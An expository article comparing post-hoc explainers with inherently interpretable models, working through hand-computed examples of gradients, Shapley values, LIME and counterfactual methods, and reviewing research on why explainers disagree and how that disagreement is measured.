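# Inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explainers: why explanations disagree, what readable architectures offer, and how trust is measured

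## Two ways to make a prediction understandable

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a tumour is malignant. The items in the description, like the borrower's income, are the model's features. Machine learning builds these models by fitting them to past cases with known outcomes, and the resulting models are often so complicated that nobody can follow how the features lead to the prediction. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make these predictions understandable.

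Researchers try to make predictions understandable in two ways. They can leave a complicated model as it is and run a separate procedure on it, called a post-hoc explainer, that describes what drove its predictions. Or they can build an inherently interpretable model, in which the parts a person reads are the parts that produce the prediction.

### A model that predicts who will fail a course

Completion rates in open online courses can be as low as 10%, so teachers have good reason to want an early warning when a student is likely to fail. Vinitra Swamy developed models that give one in a doctoral thesis at EPFL in Lausanne, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), using the click records of 26 courses with over 100,000 students. The 45 features describe behaviour, such as how many sessions a student started, what share of the available videos they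 watched, how long after a lecture's release they opened it, and how few attempts they needed for full marks on a quiz. If the software computes each feature weekly, it has a table of 225 numbers for each student by the end of week five. A neural network predicts from this table whether the student will pass or fail. On three of the courses, with five weeks of data, such networks reached balanced accuracies (the average of the success rates on passing and on failing students) of between 76.8% and 90.8%, so they are useful but still misjudge a fair number of students.

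A teacher who sees "likely to fail" next to a name will want to know why, but the network is a black box and its prediction comes without a reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Swamy's network is too complicated, while COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company released it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) adds that even a simple published formula is opaque to someone without the technical training to read it. Complexity is a harder obstacle, because even the developers of a neural network, who know every unit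 and connection in it, cannot say why it works.

A post-hoc explainer takes the finished network and one student's table and returns a short explanation, without changing the network. Often this is a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature counted toward the prediction. It may instead be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the model would have predicted a pass if this student had watched two more lectures.

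The other approach would replace the network, perhaps with a rule such as this invented one: "if the student watched under a third of the videos and passed no quiz by week three, predict fail; otherwise predict pass". Anyone who reads the rule has read the whole model. Few real models are that short, and Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition of an interpretable model. In her account, its builders have usually constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. For example, they might force predicted risk to rise with the number of missed quizzes. Interpretable models therefore range from those a person can take in whole to those under only light constraints. A model's type does not settle whether it is interpretable, either. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common assertion that linear models, which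 add up weighted features, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model with 225 terms, for example, may be hard for a person to take in.

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, put methods that read a network's internal gradients into a separate category, "in-hoc". Other authors count many of these methods as post-hoc because the methods also describe an existing model.

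### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation answers a question about one prediction, such as a teacher asking why the model expects a particular student to fail. A global explanation describes how the model treats students in general, which a university would want to know before buying the system.

Local and global explanations can't replace each other. A local explanation might correctly show that missed quizzes drove one student's prediction, even though the same network relies on something quite different for students who join late. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that local explanations therefore provide no evidence that a model is trustworthy overall. They also say that anyone approximating a complicated model must trade off the simplicity of the approximation, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy within that range.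 Explaining one student at a time keeps the approximation simple by narrowing the range. Averaging many local explanations gives something close to a global picture, but the averages can hide how the network treats students who join late.

An interpretable model can in principle serve both purposes, even if it is large. Rudin points out that a set of logical rules may be large even though the part that applies to any one person is short.

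### Faithful is not the same as easy to understand

Suppose the explanation for a student reads "stopped watching the lectures in week three". Anyone can understand it and most teachers would believe it, but the network may not have used the lecture data. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then produces similar sentences to accompany a model's decisions. The training rewards sentences that resemble human explanations, whether or not they reflect the model's reasoning.

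An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a teacher. A readable but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous, because nobody notices that it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest it may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. Faithfulness is also hard to check, and researchers have to rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

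### What makes a setting high-stakes

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning developed largely around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error does little harm. A setting is high-stakes when the decision seriously affects someone and someone has to be able to justify or contest it. The stakes depend on how the prediction is used, not on the model. If the prediction of failure triggers a friendly email, a false alarm is a nuisance. If the student loses a place on the programme because of it, they will ask for reasons and the university must be able to give them.

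Decisions made with an opaque model are harder to contest because mistakes are harder to find. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries had a typing error, over half of the questionnaires would contain at least one (about 73% if the errors are independent). A defendant who finds a wrong entry still cannot tell whether it changed the score.

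Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin finds it unclear whether any explanation offered for such a decision has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin's paper, published in a journal in 2019, argues that post-hoc explanation is the wrong tool for such settings. The explanation *g* is a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box *f* does.

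1. If *g* were completely faithful to what *f* computes, *g* would equal *f*.
2. In that case nobody would need *f*. The university could switch off the network and use the explanation, and since people can read *g*, the original would have been interpretable all along.
3. So if *f* really is a black box, *g* differs from it for at least some inputs. In Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong."
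4. The person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether their own case is one of those inputs.
5. That person therefore cannot trust the explanation, or, by extension, the model behind it.

Rudin illustrates the last two steps with an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. Its explanations are then wrong 10% of the time, and a student given one does not know whether it is one of the wrong ones. The advice in the paper's title also depends on the premise that an interpretable model of similar accuracy is available. Rudin holds that such a model is usually available for data with meaningful features. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

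Agreement between the two models' predictions is a weak test of whether the explanation is right. Consider a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. An explanation model could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then read that the prediction was "because they are black", even though the original model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

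The argument's first step can be disputed on a minor point. Two formulas can produce identical answers in different ways, so a simple *g* might match a complicated *f* everywhere without being the same computation. The practical conclusion still holds, because the university could then deploy *g*. A more serious limit is that the argument fits global explanations best. A local explanation of one student's prediction is not meant to hold for other students, so failing for them is not a defect. It may still be wrong about that student, but this has to be checked case by case and does not follow from steps 1 to 3.

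### The reply: maps are wrong too

The usual reply is that explanations are approximations but can still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which straightens the lines and misplaces the tunnels but still helps passengers find their way. Physicists similarly use the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles never interact. Fleisher responds to what he calls the "rationalization objection", the complaint that explainers work differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it. He answers that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets and still provide real understanding of them, so an explainer can do the same without matching the model perfectly or using a similar algorithm.

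This seems right as an answer to step 5, because an explanation that is wrong in some cases can still be useful in others. But the comparison with science also brings in conditions that apply to step 4. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who are sympathetic to approximations, say that a person can trust one only by knowing where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers know that Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales. Physicists can check the ideal gas law against a more exact equation and see that the extra terms hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. A teacher looking at a list of feature scores has no comparable guide to when they are reliable, and in 2018 Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations in this way.

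Sullivan sets a similar test, based on an account of idealisation from the philosophy of science. On this account, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch pollution model that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the shortcut. Sullivan found that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail the test, though she also suggests repairs. Post-hoc explanations can therefore simplify a model well, as the map analogy suggests, but this has to be shown for each explainer.

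### Five requirements for explanations people act on

A teacher needs more than faithfulness from an explanation. Swamy and colleagues list five requirements for "human-centric" uses, meaning any use where a person relies directly on a model's predictions to make decisions. Swamy's thesis keeps all five and organises its concluding chapter around them.

1. Accurate: the explanation reflects the model's real decision process, or comes with a level of confidence.
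2. Real-time: it arrives in seconds, not tens of minutes.
3. Consistent: similar cases get similar explanations, and the explanations in a series of predictions do not change drastically from one to the next.
4. Actionable: it helps someone take a sensible next step.
5. Understandable: teachers, students and patients can follow it without training in computer science.

Swamy and colleagues use the list to argue for neural networks that are interpretable by design, including their own, over both post-hoc explainers and traditional simple models. They have a stake in the argument, but their complaints are concrete. Post-hoc explanations mostly come without a measure of confidence, which would tell a teacher when to doubt them. They can change with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the computation, and different explainers often disagree. Explanations can also be slow to produce.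 Swamy reports that extracting one often took ten minutes per student, or about a week of computing for a course of a thousand students processed one after another.

Some of the requirements are easier to meet than they sound. Swamy's thesis defines consistency as stability across similar cases, but later describes it as the same model giving the same explanation for the same input. Any model without randomness passes that weaker test, even one whose explanation flips when a student watches one more video.

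Whether an explanation is actionable depends heavily on the features, whichever kind of model uses them. A student can act on a feature such as how soon they open lectures. Swamy and colleagues concede that the explanations from their own interpretable network are not actionable for a breast cancer dataset whose features describe cell nuclei.

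## How post-hoc explainers compute their answers, and why the answers differ

A teacher who runs two explainers on the same student can get two different lists of important features even if both work correctly. "Important" can mean several things, and each method computes one of them. A small example shows this with scores that are easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a model predicts how many points a student will earn from three features: study sessions per week (x₁), hours per session (x₂) and quizzes passed (x₃). Its formula is

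f = x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃

so it gives one point per hour of study and three points per quiz. Take a student with one session of four hours and one passed quiz, or (1, 4, 1) for short. The model predicts 4 + 3 = 7 points. Nobody needs an explainer for such a short formula, but explainers handle it just as they would handle a neural network.

### Slopes

The simplest method computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed:

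gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For this student, the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 3) = (4, 1, 3). Another session would add four points because the student's sessions last four hours. Another hour per session would add one point, and another quiz would add three, so the gradient ranks sessions first.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (4, 4, 3), a tie between sessions and hours. The scores add up to 11 although the model predicted 7, because the four hours of study count once for the sessions and again for the hours. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores add up properly only when the model is linear.

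In deep networks the slopes can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the slopes it finds:

SmoothGradᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution of width σ

In the example, the upward and downward noise cancels, and the result is (4, 1, 3) again. The formula for SmoothGrad varies slightly between papers, though. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses the signed average above, while Sarpong and Commey's version averages absolute values. With σ = 1, the absolute version scores the hours at about 1.17 instead of 1.

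### Comparisons with a baseline

Integrated gradients compares the student with a baseline x′, such as a student who did nothing. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the student, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The point a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 4, 1) is (α, 4α, α). The slope for sessions there is 4α, which averages 2 along the path, and sessions change by 1, so their score is 2. The slope for hours is α, which averages ½, and hours change by 4, so their score is also 2. Quizzes score 3. The scores add up to 7, the difference between the two students' predictions. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference in predictions when the model is differentiable.

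Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. An explainer adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each feature contributes when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are "present". The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Suppose absent features take the value zero. If sessions are added before hours, they contribute nothing, because sessions of zero length add no study time. If they are added after hours, they contribute 4. Each case occurs in half the orders, so sessions score 2, and hours score 2 by the same reasoning. Quizzes always contribute 3, so the scores are (2, 2,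 3) and quizzes rank first.

We can keep the model, the student and the prediction the same and change the baseline to (1, 1, 1), a student with one session of one hour and one passed quiz. The student being explained differs from this baseline only in hours, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0, 3, 0), and hours rank first.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of its d features. For a student's table of 225 numbers, that is more than 10⁶⁷ subsets, so software has to estimate the values.

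### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME makes many altered copies of the student's data, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple model *g*, usually linear, to the results. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ over z of π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps *g* simple. Implementations alter the data in different ways. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, describe LIME as shifting feature values by a small amount. Han and colleagues give that approach its own name, C-LIME, when the shifts are normally distributed, and use "LIME" for a version that switches features on or off.

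As LIME makes smaller shifts to the input, its coefficients approach the gradient. Close to any point, a smooth function is almost a straight line, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + gradient · ε, so the best-fitting line has the gradient as its coefficients. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) to show a weakness of gradients, and it also illustrates this convergence. Suppose x is the share of quizzes a student has passed and f is a score that rises steeply at first and then flattens. At x = 1 the slope is 0.034. If LIME shifts x with normal noise of width 0.5, its coefficient is about 0.77. The coefficient falls to 0.10 at width 0.3 and 0.038 at width 0.1, and at width 0.01 it equals the gradient to three decimal places.

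In the three-feature example, LIME gives (4, 1, 3) at any width if it shifts the feature values, because the noise averages out as it did for SmoothGrad. If it instead switches features off by setting them to zero, the result depends on the width. When only the closest copies count, LIME fits its model to the original student and three copies, each with one feature missing. Removing either the sessions or the hours lowers the prediction by 4 points and removing the quiz lowers it by 3, so without the simplicity penalty the scores are (4, 4, 3). When all eight on/off combinations count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are (2, 2, 3), so widening the neighbourhood moves the quiz from last place to first.

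KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to on/off copies, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The formula breaks down for the copies that keep everything or nothing, so KernelSHAP makes the fit exact there instead. With three features the six remaining copies all get the weight ⅓, and from a zero baseline the solution is (2, 2, 3), as before. The fit to those copies is rather poor. It gives 2 points to a student with one session of no length, to whom the model gives none. In practice KernelSHAP fits only a sample of the copies and often fills in absent features with values from other people's data.

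### Looking for a change that flips the prediction

Counterfactual methods search for a different input. Suppose the student needs 8 points to pass, so that 7 means "predict fail". DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, looks for k altered students c₁ to c_k who would pass, by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

The first term penalises altered students who do not get the desired prediction y, the second keeps them close to the real student, and the third rewards differences among them. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight closeness and diversity.

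If fractions are allowed, the smallest change to a single feature is an extra quarter of a session, compared with a third of a quiz or one whole hour, so sessions look most important. But if features can only change in whole steps, one more session, one more hour per session or one more quiz would each be enough, and DiCE could return any of them. The answer also depends on how the software measures distance. If hours vary ten times as much as the other features in the data, and the distance measure accounts for this, an extra hour becomes the smallest change.

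The Contrastive Explanation Method, or CEM, describes what holds the prediction in place. Its pertinent positives are features that must be present for the prediction to stand, and its pertinent negatives are features that must be absent. For this student, "no second quiz passed" is a pertinent negative, because a second quiz would lift the prediction to 10. Swamy and colleagues used pertinent negatives because they resemble counterfactuals, and turned them into importance scores with the formula

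scoreᵢ = |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ| · SDᵢ

where x̃ is the altered student and SDᵢ is the standard deviation of the feature across students. They then scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. This makes CEM comparable with LIME and SHAP, but loses something on the way. A counterfactual that needs two changes at once becomes two separate scores, and a teacher can no longer see that one change without the other would leave the prediction as it was.

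### Why correct calculations disagree

The attribution methods give these scores for the one student:

| Method | Comparison | Sessions | Hours | Quizzes | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, signed SmoothGrad, LIME with shifted values | Small changes around the student | 4 | 1 | 3 | Sessions |
| Gradient × input, LIME with features switched off (narrow) | Zero | 4 | 4 | 3 | Sessions and hours |
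| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | Quizzes |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | Hours |

Much of the disagreement arises because explainers measure different quantities. The gradient measures how the prediction responds to a small increase in a feature, while Shapley values measure how much of the gap between the student's prediction and the baseline a feature accounts for. A teacher would be wrong to read the Shapley score of 2 for sessions as "one more session adds two points", since another session adds four. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) points out that the two quantities can even have opposite signs. Suppose x sessions add 6x − x² points, so that students gain from the first three and lose from any more. A student with four sessions has gained 8 points compared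 with having none, but the gradient is −2.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases in which one feature averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome. Integrated gradients gave this feature an average score of about 2 when the baseline was zero, but its typical score fell to around zero when the baseline was the average case. Both scores are fair descriptions, but this change of baseline can drop the feature from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

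On the COMPAS data, Koenen and Wright also found that many methods disagreed about which features mattered most for a given defendant, yet their scores for any one feature rose and fell together across defendants, except when the method used plain gradients. A difference in baseline can produce this pattern. If a feature's contribution adds to the others, changing the baseline shifts every defendant's score for that feature by the same amount. The methods then agree on which defendants the feature counted for most, even when they rank different features first.

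The size of the neighbourhood determines how far from the case an explainer tests the model. For the flattening quiz score, the gradient of 0.034 makes quizzes seem unimportant because a few more or fewer would change little for this student. Integrated gradients from zero gives 0.993 because passing no quizzes would have changed the result almost completely.

When features interact, the model doesn't determine how to divide credit for their joint effect. The four study hours, for example, required both a session and time in it. Shapley values split them equally between the two features. Integrated gradients does the same here, but for x₁²·x₂ at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives (⅔, ⅓), while Shapley values give (½, ½). An explainer can instead report interactions separately. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, would give 4 points to sessions and hours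 jointly and 3 to quizzes.

When features are correlated, the scores depend on how the explainer fills in absent features. It can draw their values from the whole population (marginal or interventional sampling) or only from people who share the known features (conditional or observational sampling). The example could include a fourth feature, clicks on quizzes, which the model ignores. If passed quizzes and clicks are always equal in the data, 0 for half the students and 1 for the rest, marginal sampling gives quizzes a score of 1.5 and clicks a score of 0. Conditional sampling gives each 0.75, because knowing one value reveals the other.

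Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional sampling is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal sampling for almost all purposes, because conditional sampling confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional sampling for risk management. They object that marginal sampling tests the model on people who could not exist, such as a student who passed a quiz without clicking on it. With conditional sampling, however, race could get a score in Rudin's example of a rearrest model, even though the model does not use race.

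Finally, sampling adds noise. If software estimates the Shapley values in the example from ten random orders instead of all of them, the sessions score is four times the share of those orders in which sessions came after hours. In about one run in nine, either sessions or hours scores above 3 by chance, and quizzes no longer rank first. With a hundred orders, this practically never happens. Noise is the easiest source of disagreement to remove, because taking more samples reduces it but not the others.

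### Explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues bring eight of these methods under one description. Each picks a neighbourhood around the case and finds the linear model *g* that best matches the original model *f* there:

choose g to minimise the average of loss(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the case being explained, Z is the distribution of the changes made to it, and the loss measures the mismatch. Some methods match the outputs of *f* and others its slopes. SmoothGrad matches slopes under normally distributed noise, and it reduces to plain gradients as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients matches slopes while scaling the whole input between zero and its actual value. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, match outputs under changes that switch features on or off. On this account, explainers disagree because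 they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods and with different losses.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Then any linear explanation, however accurate near the case, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. In the example, suppose the quizzes are fixed, sessions are 0 or 1, and hours are 0 or 4. For any linear model, the predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 4) have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 4). In the original model, the study points add up to 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second. A linear model's errors at these four inputs must therefore total at least 4 points in size, so it is off by at least one point at one of them.

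The theorem rules out an explainer that is best for all purposes, but once someone has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, there is a best explanation for that choice. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may also be far from the student, and a teacher may never need an explanation there.

Han and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of test can affect which explainers do best. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then used each method to identify the least important features for 100 test cases. If a method is right, changing those features should barely affect the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. In both tests, the best methods were those that change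 the data in a similar way to the test itself.

The choice of explainer depends on what the explanation is for. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the original model when that model is linear. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5), gradients return the weights, (2, 1), while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP with a zero baseline return weight times value, (2, 5). For data with continuous values, the recommendation therefore favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Koenen and Wright instead hold that an ideal attribution for a linear model is proportional to weight times value, and that plain gradients are unsuitable for describing a feature's effect on a prediction. Gradients suit a developer who wants to recover the formula, while weight times value suits a student who wants to know where the points came from. Explainers can disagree in this way even when the model is a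 sum of two terms.

### Does a disagreement tell us anything about the model?

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that most disagreements between attribution methods reveal little about the model because they reflect choices made in setting up the methods. They argue that a disagreement is informative only to the extent that both methods share a value function (the rule for what the model predicts when features are absent), a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution.

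When two explainers give different answers, one proposal is for researchers to first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. They would then compare the methods' value functions and baselines, and rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. They would report that the methods disagree only if a difference remains.

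This is good advice for researchers because it would prevent many pointless comparisons. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP, for example, compute different quantities, so their results can differ without conflicting. The survey's ten-item checklist of details to report, including the baseline, value function and number of samples, would make such cases easy to spot.

Disagreement between methods can still be informative about the model if the person comparing them knows what choices each method makes. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero give (4, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 3), so they agree about quizzes and differ about sessions and hours. For a linear model with a zero baseline they would agree about everything, so someone who had never seen the formula could infer that sessions and hours do not enter it as simple weighted terms. Similarly, one can infer from the gap between 0.034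 and 0.993 that the quiz score has flattened out. Two methods that share all four choices often compute nearly the same thing. If they still disagree, the cause is probably too few samples in the software rather than anything about the model.

Some explainers are also inaccurate. Carmichael and Scheirer tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of artificial models whose true contributions they could calculate. They compared totals for features that interact, so any split of the four study hours between sessions and hours was acceptable if the two scores added up to the right amount. SHAP did best, but all five began to fail as models gained more features and more complicated interactions. When two explainers disagree about a large model, the disagreement may therefore come from errors as well as differences of definition, and nobody can tell which from the two lists alone.

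### What the person reading the list needs to know

The principle helps least where explanations matter most, because users rarely see the choices behind an attribution, as Sarpong and Commey acknowledge. The teacher sees "most important feature: quizzes passed", without the baseline, and may advise the student accordingly. Different settings would have put sessions or hours at the top and led to different advice. A second explainer that disagrees is useful to the teacher because it shows that the first list depended on something nobody had mentioned.

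Part of the remedy is to make clear which question an explanation answers. Two examples are "Compared with a student who did nothing, this student gained three points from the quiz" and "One more session of the same length would add four points". Both are longer than a bar chart label, but they are correct and hard to misread. They do not contradict each other, and a teacher can see which one is relevant to the decision.

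A clearly worded explanation of a complicated model can still tell the user little about it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much a user learns about a model from one explanation. They start with all the models that fit what the user already knows and give the same prediction for the student, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, as measured by how well its members can fit random noise. Gradients and counterfactuals fail this test if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP fails it for decision trees of unrestricted size. Intuitively, gradients fail because a function with a known slope at one point can still bend sharply just beyond it.

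Even if the gradient is correct at the student's own point, these results mean that the teacher cannot safely use it to predict what the model would do for a slightly different student, or for the same student next week. Real networks may be smoother than the worst cases in the proofs, but the teacher usually has no assurance of this.

Günther and colleagues show that the explanations become informative once the developer discloses more. A gradient is informative if the developer also promises that the model's slopes and curvature stay small, and SHAP on a decision tree is informative if the developer discloses a limit on the tree's depth. The developer can also certify that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case, such as every student whose study time is within an hour of this student's. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explainers would,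 without such additions, satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

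## How often explainers disagree

How often explainers disagree on real data depends on what counts as a disagreement, which researchers have mostly defined by asking people who use explainers at work. The resulting definition covers two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. It does not cover the separate case of two equally accurate models, which can rely on different features.

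### What data scientists call a disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies who used explainers such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the results disagree. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so data scientists in general may notice disagreements much less often.

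Most participants looked at the top five to ten features. They considered two explanations to disagree when the explanations had different top features (21 people), gave the top features different signs (19), put them in a different order (18), or reversed the order of two features the participant cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One participant had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted toward a loan denial and another in which it counted against the same denial.

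Almost no participants compared the scores themselves, and all but one said that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable. This fits the earlier point that a gradient and a Shapley value measure different quantities.

### Six measures and one refused loan

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and two explainers score the four features as follows, with positive scores pushing toward refusal:

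- Explanation A: bankruptcy +0.40, income −0.30, age +0.20, debt +0.10
- Explanation B: income −0.50, bankruptcy −0.30, debt +0.20, age +0.10

Four of the measures look only at the top k features, ranked by the size of their scores without the sign. The other two use any set of features the user chooses. With k = 3, and with all four features for the last two measures, the results are:

| Measure | What it computes | A and B |
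|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.6 |
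| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings | 4/6 |

Both top-three lists contain bankruptcy and income, so feature agreement is 2/3. The two features have swapped places, which makes rank agreement zero, and only income has the same sign in both. Spearman's correlation for n features is

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the number of places feature i moves between the rankings. Each of the four features moves one place, so the result is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. For the last measure, there are six pairs of features, and the explanations reverse two of them: bankruptcy and income, and age and debt.

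The measures give such different results because each leaves something out. A loan officer would probably be most troubled that the bankruptcy's attribution changes sign, but rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't account for signs.

The values also need to be compared with what two unrelated rankings would produce. Any two top-three lists drawn from the same four features share at least two of them, so the feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible value. On average, two unrelated rankings of n features have a feature agreement of k/n, a rank agreement of 1/n, a pairwise rank agreement of one half and a rank correlation of zero.

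Rank agreement can make two similar explanations look completely different. Suppose two explainers produce the same list of 11 features, except that the second puts a new feature at the top and pushes the last one off the end. The lists share 10 of 11 features in the same order, but every shared feature has moved down a place, so rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses:

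(1/k) Σ [1 − |rank in A − rank in B| / k], summed over the features in both top-k lists

This gives 0.83 for the two long lists and 0.44 for the loan. On real data it also gave higher agreement scores than the strict version, so claims about severe disagreement depend partly on which measure the researchers chose.

### Results for defendants and borrowers

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to two tabular datasets. One has seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and the models predicted whether the COMPAS score put a defendant at low or high risk. The other, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability), a neural network and two models made of many decision trees on each dataset.

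The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The last four need a model's gradients, so the researchers could not run them on the tree models. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, which rules out sampling noise as the main cause of the disagreement.

For the neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Average feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so even unrelated rankings would score about 0.71 on feature agreement.

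Rank agreement fell as the lists got longer. Unrelated rankings would score 1/n at any list length, so the drop suggests that explainers agree more about the first one or two features than about the next few.

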